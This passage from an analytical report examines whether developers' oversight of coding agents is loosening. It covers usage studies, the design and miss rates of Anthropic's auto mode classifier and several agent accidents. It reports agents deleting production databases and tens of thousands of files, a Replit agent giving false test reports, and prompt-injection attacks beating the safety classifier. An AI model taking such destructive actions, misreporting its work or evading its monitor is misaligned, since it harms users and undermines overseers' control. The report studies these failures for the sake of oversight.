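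The researchers sorted sessions by who wrote the committed code. Humans wrote all of it in 25 percent of sessions, and humans and agents shared the work in 34 percent. In the other 41 percent, which the researchers call vibe coding, the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the code. Vibe coding grew from under 20 percent of sessions in February to over 50 percent in recent months. These figures measure how much of the code developers delegate, not whether they approve the agent's actions, since a developer can let an agent write every line and still answer every permission prompt.

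Looking only at Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 percent of turns, depending on the coding mode. In every mode, users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, meaning that their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2 percent of prompts. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September, even as vibe coding became the most common way of working.

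This is good evidence that people who let an agent write all their code still pay attention to the results, but weaker evidence that they supervise its actions. Someone can write "this still doesn't work" after opening the program and seeing an error, without reading any of the agent's commands. If the agent had copied a password while building a feature that worked, the user would have seen nothing to push back on. Pushback also comes after the turn has finished, so it can lead to a correction but cannot prevent what the agent has already done. The figure is approximate because a small language model labeled the messages, and it agreed with human annotators on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

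SWE-chat and Anthropic's study differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, and treats this as a form of oversight. In SWE-chat, people interrupted more often than the agent asked, and the agent asked in only 3.0 to 3.2 percent of turns. Definitions may explain part of the difference. SWE-chat describes clarification in terms of the agent's question tool, while Anthropic had a model identify why the agent stopped and included requests for passwords and choices between approaches.

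Anthropic found that interruptions rise with a person's experience, whereas Baumann and colleagues found them stable over calendar time. Both could be true if new people kept arriving as others gained experience, and the number of repositories in SWE-chat more than tripled between its two releases. Still, the developers in SWE-chat had sought out a new tool for tracking agents, and they interrupted no more often than Anthropic's beginners did.

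One finding in SWE-chat supports the view that supervision changes form. The step that ends the agent's planning and starts the work made up 14.7 percent of the agent's last actions before a user interrupted, but only 0.1 percent of all tool calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with users rejecting 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its permission requests. Users evidently examine plans closely. However, a plan to "update the date library" does not show what the library's installation script will run, so reading plans carefully cannot substitute for checking risky commands.

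SWE-chat also measures code quality, which the other usage studies do not. It scanned the code for known kinds of security weakness before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that humans wrote alone and 0.15 for shared work. However, a third of the findings came from one rule about how projects refer to third-party build steps, and the projects may differ in other ways. The scans measure weaknesses in the finished code, not damage during a session. The worst sessions may also be missing, because the logging tool saves no log if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely.

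### Broad rules, bypass mode and planted commands

Anthropic's post on auto mode, first published in August, gives the most direct figures on how far people have loosened their settings. The post also promotes a product, since it explains why a model should review actions instead of the user. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had themselves created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which amount to nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

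Allow rules have grown faster than one would expect if each new group of users behaved like the last, but this does not prove that individuals are loosening their settings. Because saved rules persist, the share of people with at least one will tend to rise as accounts get older. The count is the same whether a developer saved a rule in a hurry and forgot it or saved it after careful thought. The figures also cover everyone active at a given moment, so the rise may again partly reflect which users stay.

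Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse dangerous requests, which approval rates alone cannot show. Through a research company, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The command did not run even when testers approved it.

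Testers refused about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. This fits the research on habituation and is the clearest evidence so far that approving many prompts makes people worse at spotting a bad one. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, some who saw it early and others who saw it late. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the command would appear. If the timing depended on how many prompts a tester got through, people who clicked through prompts quickly would be overrepresented among the late cases.

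The test covers a single session, whereas the claim about drift concerns months of work. It also removed the main reason for caution, because paid testers in an artificial project have no customer records to lose. Developers working on their own systems might do better, but they face deadlines and distractions from other work, and they do not know that anyone is watching. The 17 percent at the start means that most testers would have approved a dangerous command even before fatigue had much time to build up.

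The same post is the only one of these sources that compares actual harm. From May to June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the damage in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions.

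If the comparison is sound, fewer prompts did not mean more damage, at least when a second model took over the review. But the percentages are of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so if auto mode sessions were more likely to be flagged for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would be lower even if the harm per session were the same. People also chose their own modes, and a developer who switches to manual approval for risky production work, as the Gusto engineer does, puts the dangerous sessions in the manual group. The comparison also excludes bypass mode, where the drift described in the previous section would end.

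### The survey of 203 developers

Usage records of what people clicked don't show how carefully they looked. Wu and colleagues asked developers how they review code and how they approve actions, so they could compare the two habits in the same person. They recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, in August and September 2026. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and apparent bots, and then 251 responses from social media and referrals that were completed in under 13 minutes. Just under two thirds of the respondents lived in the United States. They had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily.

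The survey asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of action without close review. Twenty-one percent answered "often" or "very often" for reading passwords or other sensitive files, and 36 percent did so for using the internet or connected external tools. Sixty-four percent gave one of these answers for at least one type of action.

Reviewing code carefully made little difference. The same figure was 61 percent among the 105 careful code reviewers and 67 percent among the others, a gap small enough to be chance. However, people who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It may also be that people who are careful in general do both.

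Respondents also rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. In 48 of the 77 pairings of an activity with a type of action, respondents who gave agents more autonomy in the activity also tended to approve the action without close review more often. These correlations were weak to moderate, ranging from 0.16 to 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

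A developer could reasonably read fewer prompts after setting up a sandbox or restricting what the agent can reach. Wu and colleagues tested whether people who gave agents more freedom also used more safeguards. They compared autonomy ratings with safeguard use across 110 pairs of the two and found no significant relation in any of them, though with 203 respondents some modest relations could have gone undetected. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what agents did.

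Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in ratings of how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between the agents' activities explained 2.1 percent. If developers were matching freedom to risk, the activity should matter more. Even the 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

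The most surprising result is that 70 percent of respondents aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those aware of none. The odds, meaning the probability of doing this divided by the probability of not doing it, were about 2.3 in the aware group and 0.8 in the other, a ratio of about 3. After adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents and how they were recruited, the odds ratio was 2.76, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.32 to 5.78. The odds ratio is larger than the ratio of probabilities, which was 1.6 in the raw figures.

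Knowing about incidents probably does not make people careless. Heavy users hear about more problems and approve more requests, and two questions about frequency and length of use may not fully measure how heavily someone relies on agents. People who approve without looking may also have more mishaps of their own to know about. Or experienced people may have moved their attention from prompts to the agent's output, as 57 percent of all respondents reported doing. Wu and colleagues list this last explanation as a hypothesis for future work. Whatever the cause, the result counts against the idea that telling developers about accidents will be enough to make them read prompts.

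### Why these patterns do not prove drift

Wu and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they cannot distinguish a developer who used to read every prompt from one who never did. Their results are what drift over time would produce, with developers granting more freedom out of habit rather than according to the stakes, and not adding safeguards to match. But the same results could also arise if some people have always been more relaxed about risk than others. The large share of variation that lies between developers fits that explanation just as well.

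Approving an action without close review is also not always a lapse. Someone who has run the same test command a hundred times in a container has good reason not to study it. The survey did not cover saved allow rules or whether the actions people approved without close review were dangerous.

Studies that ask people to recall how they have changed provide slightly better evidence. However, the third of respondents who told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful were relying on memory. Few people in the survey were newcomers, since only 5 percent had used AI assistants for less than six months and 61 percent had used them for more than a year. The study also found that scrutiny depends on the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. A developer may therefore skim prompts before a deadline and read them closely again afterward, rather than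 becoming steadily less careful.

Experience can also go with more checking. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compared projects' core developers with occasional contributors, using 6,819 accepted agent-written changes. Core developers engaged more deeply in reviews and suggested alternative solutions, while occasional contributors tended to merge changes even when verification was incomplete. The comparison concerns experience with a project, not with an agent, and the study left out rejected changes. The finding suggests that knowing the consequences of a mistake can keep people careful even when they know the tool well.

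### Studies that follow the same people

Few studies follow the same developers over time. Vella and Blincoe (2026) note in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* that most research on coding assistants captures a single moment. Yearly industry surveys question a different group each time. Vella and Blincoe sent the same professional engineers a questionnaire in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of 158 eligible people in the first round, 95 completed both questionnaires.

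Most participants thought they were spending less time on nearly all development tasks, and 82 percent reported spending less time writing code. Over the six months, the balance shifted modestly from creating code toward verifying it. Vella and Blincoe call the new work of directing, evaluating and correcting the AI "supervisory engineering". This gives some support to the idea that supervision changes form, but the study measured perceived time, not what participants approved. It also required participants to be using AI assistants in both rounds, which excluded anyone who had stopped. Much of the tooling at the time suggested code but did not run commands, so there was less to approve.

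*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students using GitHub Copilot on a large program for only about ten days. It measured how much they trusted the tool, but not what that trust led them to do. The paper also lists as a limitation that asking people about trust may change their answers by making them think about it.

The study of code reviewers described earlier remains the best evidence on behavior, but it concerns finished code, and the agents were improving at the same time. None of the studies in this section can fully remove that last difficulty. Each also leaves some people out, and few record any harm:

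| Study | Same people over time? | Who is missing | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February study | Accounts ranked by sessions, published as an average | People who stopped using Claude Code | None for Claude Code sessions |
| Jellyfish Research | No | Developers outside its client companies | None |
| Baumann and colleagues | No, rates by date | Private projects and sessions whose output developers abandoned | Security weaknesses in committed code |
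| Anthropic's auto mode post | No | In the harm comparison, accounts that did not share data | A model's grading of flagged sessions |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Developers who had given up agents | None |
| Vella and Blincoe | Yes, twice in six months | The 63 people who did not complete both rounds | None |

Anthropic could answer part of the question from its existing records. Because it can link sessions across time, it could check how users who reached 750 sessions behaved in their first 50. If 40 percent of them already used full auto-approve at the start, the rise in the published curve would come from who stays, but if only 20 percent did, these users changed their behavior. Outside researchers could run a smaller version of this test on interruptions using SWE-chat, where 78 percent of users contributed more than one session.

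## How teams and tool makers come to accept a looser standard

Vaughan's theory is about groups. When one developer stops reading approval prompts, that habit becomes a standard only if colleagues copy it, an employer permits it or the toolmaker builds it into the product. Several writers have applied her idea to groups that make or use software, with very different kinds of evidence.

### From software teams to AI laboratories

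The software engineer Dan Luu applied the term to software teams at the end of 2015 in *Normalization of deviance*, where he wrote that he had never seen anyone use it about software. Boing Boing's *Normalizing deviance* (2015) shared the essay with a wider readership on 31 December.

Luu took his list of causes from a paper by John Banja on hospitals. Staff find a rule inefficient, or break it for the patient's good, or assume it exists for less careful people. In one of Banja's cases, an anesthesiologist switched off a ventilator for an X-ray and failed to turn it back on. Staff had silenced the alarms indefinitely, possibly because the beeping annoyed them, and the patient died. A developer who turns off approval prompts is doing something similar, since prompts and alarms both interrupt people often enough that they want to be rid of them.

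In a similar software case from the essay, an engineer at a cloud company released a configuration that had failed its tests, then overrode a second rule when the trial deployment also failed, because he was sure the configuration was correct. The configuration was correct, but it exposed a bug in the underlying software. Luu concludes that people are bad at predicting how failures spread, which is why teams need fixed rules and why those rules look stupid to the people who have to follow them.

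Luu draws on his experience at work, stories about companies he mostly doesn't name, and Banja's paper. He picked the stories for being shocking, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Many of the engineers he describes also knew they were breaking a rule, so they were more like corner-cutters than the rule-followers Vaughan found at NASA. In January 2016, the security writer Bruce Schneier applied Banja's list to computer security in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* and pointed readers to Luu.

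In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea of normalization of deviance to language models. He was concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies treat a model's output as reliable even though the model will not consistently follow instructions, and that they drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

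As Willison relays it, this argument rests on the analogy with Challenger and on a known weakness of the models, and it doesn't document any particular company becoming less cautious. It also accounts for attackers, which the shuttle didn't face. A year without incidents may mean that an agent resists attacks, or only that attackers haven't yet bothered with it, and they may start once many agents run unsupervised. Willison had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm, and he publicly predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026.

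*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines the companies that build the models. It identifies four mechanisms: production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from past success, and the erosion of independent oversight. It traces these through the Challenger disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It argues that AI laboratories show all four at once. They race one another, treat each uneventful release as proof that their tests work, and separate safety researchers from the people who decide on releases. They also write and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

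Their point that industry practice becomes the baseline in a young technology without a mature standard applies directly to coding agents. NASA's engineers had a written design requirement that hot gas should not reach the seals. There is no comparable document on how much a coding agent may do without asking, so a practice that would look deviant against a mature standard can become the standard.

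Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. They acknowledge that the departures of safety researchers and the repeated rewriting of safety policies fit their account, but also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they suggest looking at what drives changes to a policy over many revisions. New information about safety would point to learning, while competitors' actions would point to normalization. They leave that analysis to future work.

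### How a shortcut spreads

Suppose the developer of the invoice program has saved a rule that lets the agent run any Python command, but has also learned to watch closely whenever the agent works near the payment code. If the team keeps the settings file in the project's repository, the rule can reach every colleague who works there, but the developer's habit of watching won't. A colleague who has the rule without the habit takes a larger risk than the developer did, though neither of them chose this.

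Claude Code limits how far a shortcut can spread through a project file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if the file sets bypass mode, Claude Code uses Manual mode instead, and if it sets auto mode, Claude Code uses the built-in default, which is now auto mode anyway. Administrators have more control. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used centrally managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Someone is at least responsible for that decision, whereas nobody may remember why a rule is in the project file.

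People also copy one another directly, without any file. Luu relays the programmer Julia Evans's description of how a newcomer adjusts to a bad practice. The newcomer is appalled, and longer-serving colleagues reply that they know about it and are concerned. The newcomer gets used to it and gives the next arrival the same reply. Luu points out that newcomers notice such problems most clearly when they have the least influence. By the time they know whom to persuade, the practice no longer bothers them.

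A tool can also hide the looser standard. Luu describes `@flaky`, a small library for tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Teams used it to run a test several times and report a pass if any run passed, though his colleagues from three companies guessed that it reported a failure if any run failed. An engineer who joined such a team would see green test results and have no reason to ask what "passing" meant there. Broad allow rules for agents could mislead a newcomer in the same way, because the session log does not record which approvals a person considered.

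### A target for output

Pressure to produce more can reduce checking even if nobody argues for checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer emailed the engineers in June 2025 with a goal of doubling productivity in twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

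The reviewers did not keep pace. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Human review changed in both coverage and depth:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
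| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the shares and the volume are measured from the same starting point, the company's reviewers together commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

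The details suggest overload rather than growing trust in the agents. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labeled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month. The AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to merge after a human first looked at them. Reviewers were therefore not exempting agent code from scrutiny, but they had more to read overall. This fits Rasmussen's account of people retreating from an unacceptable workload better than it fits a group that has redefined danger.

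The target may have mattered less than its publicity suggests. Output barely moved when the email went out, but rose when each developer started using the tools and again as they used them more. He and colleagues had review figures from only one company and no comparison group, so they cannot separate the target's effect from that of the tools. The target did make merged pull requests the number everybody watched, and that count does not show who read them. Late in the period, the company made part of the change official by routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

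Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier work, the usual warning sign, declined slightly. After an AI-authored pull request, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within one or two weeks than to open a new feature. A manager could reasonably take these results as a reason to continue. He and colleagues take them only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and because a growing total dilutes the share. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, a nearly flat share still means almost three times as many reverts. Developers can also revert only the faults they notice, so the share depends partly on the attention that was declining.

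### Smooth from a distance

*Common reverberations of introducing AI* (John Allspaw, 2026) explains how an organization can overlook the complications a new technology brings. It uses a pattern that the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker described for opaque new technology. The technology adds abilities, and other people's expectations rise to match. It also adds complications, and its users invent workarounds. Because the workarounds hide the complications, the system appears from a distance to run smoothly. Eventually something happens that the workarounds don't cover, and outsiders call it human error.

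In Allspaw's version for coding agents, developers make private rules, such as never trusting the agent with login code or banning `git push` in their personal instructions. The company has no record of these rules and sets aside no time for them, but it soon treats the extra output as normal. As the volume grows, the same developers begin to scan code instead of evaluating it. When a flaw gets through, people who weren't involved conclude that the developer should have caught it in review.

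Allspaw invented these scenarios to be plausible and offers no data for them. They are useful because they challenge the usual suspicion of informal practice. He thinks private tricks and rules of thumb are often the only things keeping such a system working. If so, a company that loosens its official standard because nothing has gone wrong may be relying on precautions it doesn't know about. It may at the same time be raising output to a level at which people drop those precautions.

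Better records would help, but only a fifth of the developers in a survey by Wu and colleagues log or audit what their agents do. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows with no telemetry (automatic records of use) "would be very dangerous".

Records of blocked actions also need interpretation. Engineers at Gusto found that about 10 percent of their session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained an action that auto mode had blocked, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewing model is useful. But in Anthropic's own tests, auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If blocks were independent, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one block. The Gusto figure could therefore consist largely of false alarms, and only someone who read the blocked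 actions could tell. One Gusto engineer did say that the blocks he saw made sense.

### Auto mode's two stages

Tool makers can change the standard for all their users by changing a default. When auto mode launched on 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the existing setting, which required approval for every file write and shell command, as "a safe default". On 7 August, the company announced that auto mode would become the default instead. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans switched from 14 August, and the remaining plans followed.

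In his post for Anthropic, John Hughes writes that Claude Code hides both tool results and the agent's own explanations from the classifier. It hides the explanations because an agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Hughes's team also tried showing the classifier only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had clearly asked for.

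The review has two stages. First, the classifier gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to lean toward blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route instead of working around the block.

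The second stage can release an action that the first stage stopped, but it never sees the ones that the first stage let through. It therefore reduces false alarms at the price of more misses, as Anthropic's results show:

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
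| 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic could have shipped the first stage alone, which would have stopped more dangerous actions but interrupted harmless work about twenty times as often. By shipping both stages, it deliberately gave up some safety for far fewer interruptions, and it published the numbers.

The 17 percent comes from a small sample. Taking it as 9 misses in 52, the Wilson formula, which behaves well for small samples, gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate:

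(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, this is 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9 to 30 percent. The classifier may miss one overstep in eleven or nearly one in three. (The first stage's 6.6 percent doesn't match any whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs, which would change the calculation slightly.)

In most of the misses that Hughes's team examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. The team tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

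Hughes calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run in bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

### Better than people clicking through

Anthropic's announcement in August rests on a different comparison, with what developers actually do. The main evidence is the study of paid testers described earlier, in which people refused only 13.6 percent of the planted dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the whole result:

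| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode's classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused. Keeping the human prompt as a second check would therefore have stopped only 6 more commands out of 1,053, and moving the careful minority to auto mode would have reduced safety only slightly. On this evidence, a typical developer's reflexive approval adds almost no protection.

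However, the classifier probably had an advantage on these commands. The researchers had swapped clearly dangerous commands in for ordinary requests, so the commands are unlikely to have matched what the tester had asked for, and the classifier checks for that mismatch. The 52 real oversteps were harder to catch because they grew out of the user's own task. Nobody has measured how often ordinary developers would refuse those, and Anthropic's set can't be used to estimate this, since it includes actions chosen because an employee had refused them.

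Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real sessions and shared the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external testing that found a miss rate as high as 81 percent and 36.8 percent of actions outside the classifier's reach, where edits inside the project fall by design. The 81 percent worst case and the 7 percent average come from different tests, possibly of different versions, and the gap between them is a reason not to treat any single figure as auto mode's miss rate.

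Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, and the company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, attacks on the newest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the test measures the models' resistance much more than the classifier's. Ten repetitions of one scenario are also far from ten independent trials. If each scenario counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 24 on the success rate of attacks of this kind.

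The other widely repeated figure is Vorwerck's claim that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. She does not define an interruption or give the period, the number of sessions or the method. If approval prompts count as interruptions, removing them lengthens the gaps even if the prompts were worth answering. The figure is good evidence that auto mode is convenient, but it does not measure safety.

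### Willison's objection

On the day auto mode launched, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he remained unconvinced by AI-based defenses against prompt injection because they are not deterministic, so the same defense may stop an attack once and miss it the next time. He preferred a sandbox's fixed rules. He also noticed that the default settings let the agent install any package on a project's dependency list. If the list doesn't fix exact versions, an attacker who corrupts one of those packages can get onto the developer's machine without the classifier blocking the install.

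The objection is strongest where there is an attacker. A miss rate of 7 percent is tolerable for accidents, which aren't deliberate, but an attacker can try variations until one gets through and then use it on everyone. A few weeks after the default changed, Willison (2026) reported Rehberger's claim of an attack that beat auto mode 80 percent of the time, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

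The objection is weaker when the danger is the agent's own mistakes. A sandbox cannot determine whether the user meant "delete the old branches" to cover the shared server, and if the task requires production credentials, the sandbox has to allow them. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an attempt to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training work in progress. Fixed rules could have prevented that only by denying the agent access it may have needed for its job.

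Willison conceded part of the argument in August, writing that he "absolutely" believed auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that auto mode had still let through 11 percent of the planted commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He decided to put his own effort into running agents where they cannot reach anything harmful.

### Re-engineering or drift

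The change of default was arguably re-engineering, because Anthropic made it openly, while drifting organizations loosen their standards without noticing. Anthropic announced the change a week ahead, published its test results, including the failures, and let users and administrators keep Manual mode. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. It also tightened some rules. The classifier will now never approve sending secrets to an outside destination, and Anthropic made specific repairs in response to Apollo's attacks. Under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, standards that change in response to new safety information are a sign of learning.

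The old standard also hadn't worked. If users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and testers approve most of the dangerous ones, then requiring human approval does little more than record that somebody clicked. An engineer who discovers that a safeguard doesn't work should replace it.

The argument that the standard drifted starts with a change in what auto mode was compared with. In his post on the design, Hughes compared it with both careful review and no review, and found it worse than careful review. By August the question was whether auto mode was as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The advice for production still calls for careful review, but that is no longer the standard for everyone else. Similarly, in the sequence of decisions Vaughan described, reviewers compared new damage with what the last review had accepted and seldom went back to the original requirement.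 With auto mode, users' weakened oversight became the baseline, and the announcement cites that weakening, including the quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode, among its reasons for the change.

Production pressure is visible too. Anthropic writes that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models for long-running work alone for hours, and that business customers who use it complete about 25 percent more pull requests. Anthropic gains from fewer interruptions, and it also designed the central experiment and chose what to compare. This doesn't make the results false, and the extra output is far too small to cancel the benefit of missing fewer commands. The testers missed 86 percent of the planted commands and auto mode missed 11 percent, so developers would have to give their agents about eight times as much work before the same number of such commands got through.

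Both descriptions can be true because they concern different questions. The fact that nobody kept to the old standard is good evidence that it wasn't protecting anyone, and so a good reason to look for another, but it doesn't show how much protection is enough. The new default is very likely safer for developers who approved prompts by reflex. For developers who read every prompt and had not saved Manual mode as a preference, the update weakened the check on subtle oversteps, and Anthropic's evidence for the change barely covers them.

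Anthropic also compares auto mode only with Manual mode and bypass mode, leaving out the main alternatives. One is a sandbox that asks for approval only when the agent tries to cross its boundary, which Hughes sets aside as laborious to configure. Another is a mixed design like the one that Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, began building before auto mode existed and shelved when it shipped. In his prototype, a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. If people refuse more when they are asked less often, as the testers' better performance early in a session suggests, such a design might catch some of the oversteps that the classifier excuses.

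## Accidents with unsupervised coding agents and what came before them

If developers drift into trusting agents too much, some of them should eventually have accidents, and those accidents should follow earlier shortcuts that nobody corrected while they were harmless. Four accidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to check for such shortcuts.

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform for building software by describing it in plain language, deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lost one of its services for 13 hours after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. In February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the system behind the online courses of Alexey Grigorev, founder of DataTalks.Club. In September 2026, a developer of software for analyzing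 stock options reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files. (The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a different matter, because OpenAI was testing the agents involved and no developer's settings were at issue.)

| | Replit | AWS and Kiro | Grigorev | Stock-options project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could do | Change the code and the live database | Change a live service with an operator's permissions | Create and delete cloud infrastructure for two projects | Write and run scripts that deleted files |
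| How it had that freedom | The platform did not separate test data from live data | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected | He let it run infrastructure commands without reading the plans | The developer asked it to work on copies, but links in them led to the originals |
| Earlier warnings | Invented data and false test reports | Employees describe a second outage, in an unclear order | Advice to keep the projects apart, then an unexpected list of new resources | None reported |
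| What was lost | Records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | 13 hours of service in one region | 2.5 years of course data and the visible backups | 48,218 files and the project's Git history |
| What came back | The data, through a rollback | The service | The database, after 24 hours | Nothing, by the developer's account |
| What changed | Separate databases, better rollback, work on a planning-only mode | Mandatory peer review for production access, staff training | He reads every plan and runs the commands himself | Nothing reported |

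Grigorev's and Lemkin's cases are the best documented because both men described them publicly and in detail. Amazon disputes the main press account of its outage, and the only source for the stock-options case is a Reddit post that is no longer online.

### Grigorev's course platform

Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* gives a timeline of the evening of 26 February 2026. He was moving a website to AWS with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written configuration. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. Claude Code recommended keeping the website separate from the Terraform setup that already ran his course platform, but he decided to combine them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

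At about 10 p.m. Grigorev let the agent run Terraform's plan command and then the command that carries out the plan, without reviewing the plan himself. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform started to create everything again. When he saw a long list of new resources, he stopped the agent and asked why. He cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

He then asked the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then reported that it could not finish with the AWS tool and would run `terraform destroy`, since that would be "cleaner and simpler".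 This seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead. The command removed the database, the private network, the server cluster and the load balancers.

Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but it would not have destroyed the platform on its own, because Terraform deletes only what its state file lists. The command became dangerous when the old file was restored as part of Grigorev's attempt to correct the first mistake.

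An approval prompt from the agent would probably not have saved the database, because the agent had named the command before running it and Grigorev had agreed with the reason. He needed to read the list of resources that Terraform was about to delete, which would have included his production database. Terraform normally pauses for confirmation at that point, but according to his timeline, the command ran with Terraform's auto-approve option, which skips the pause. He blames himself for treating these commands as something he could delegate.

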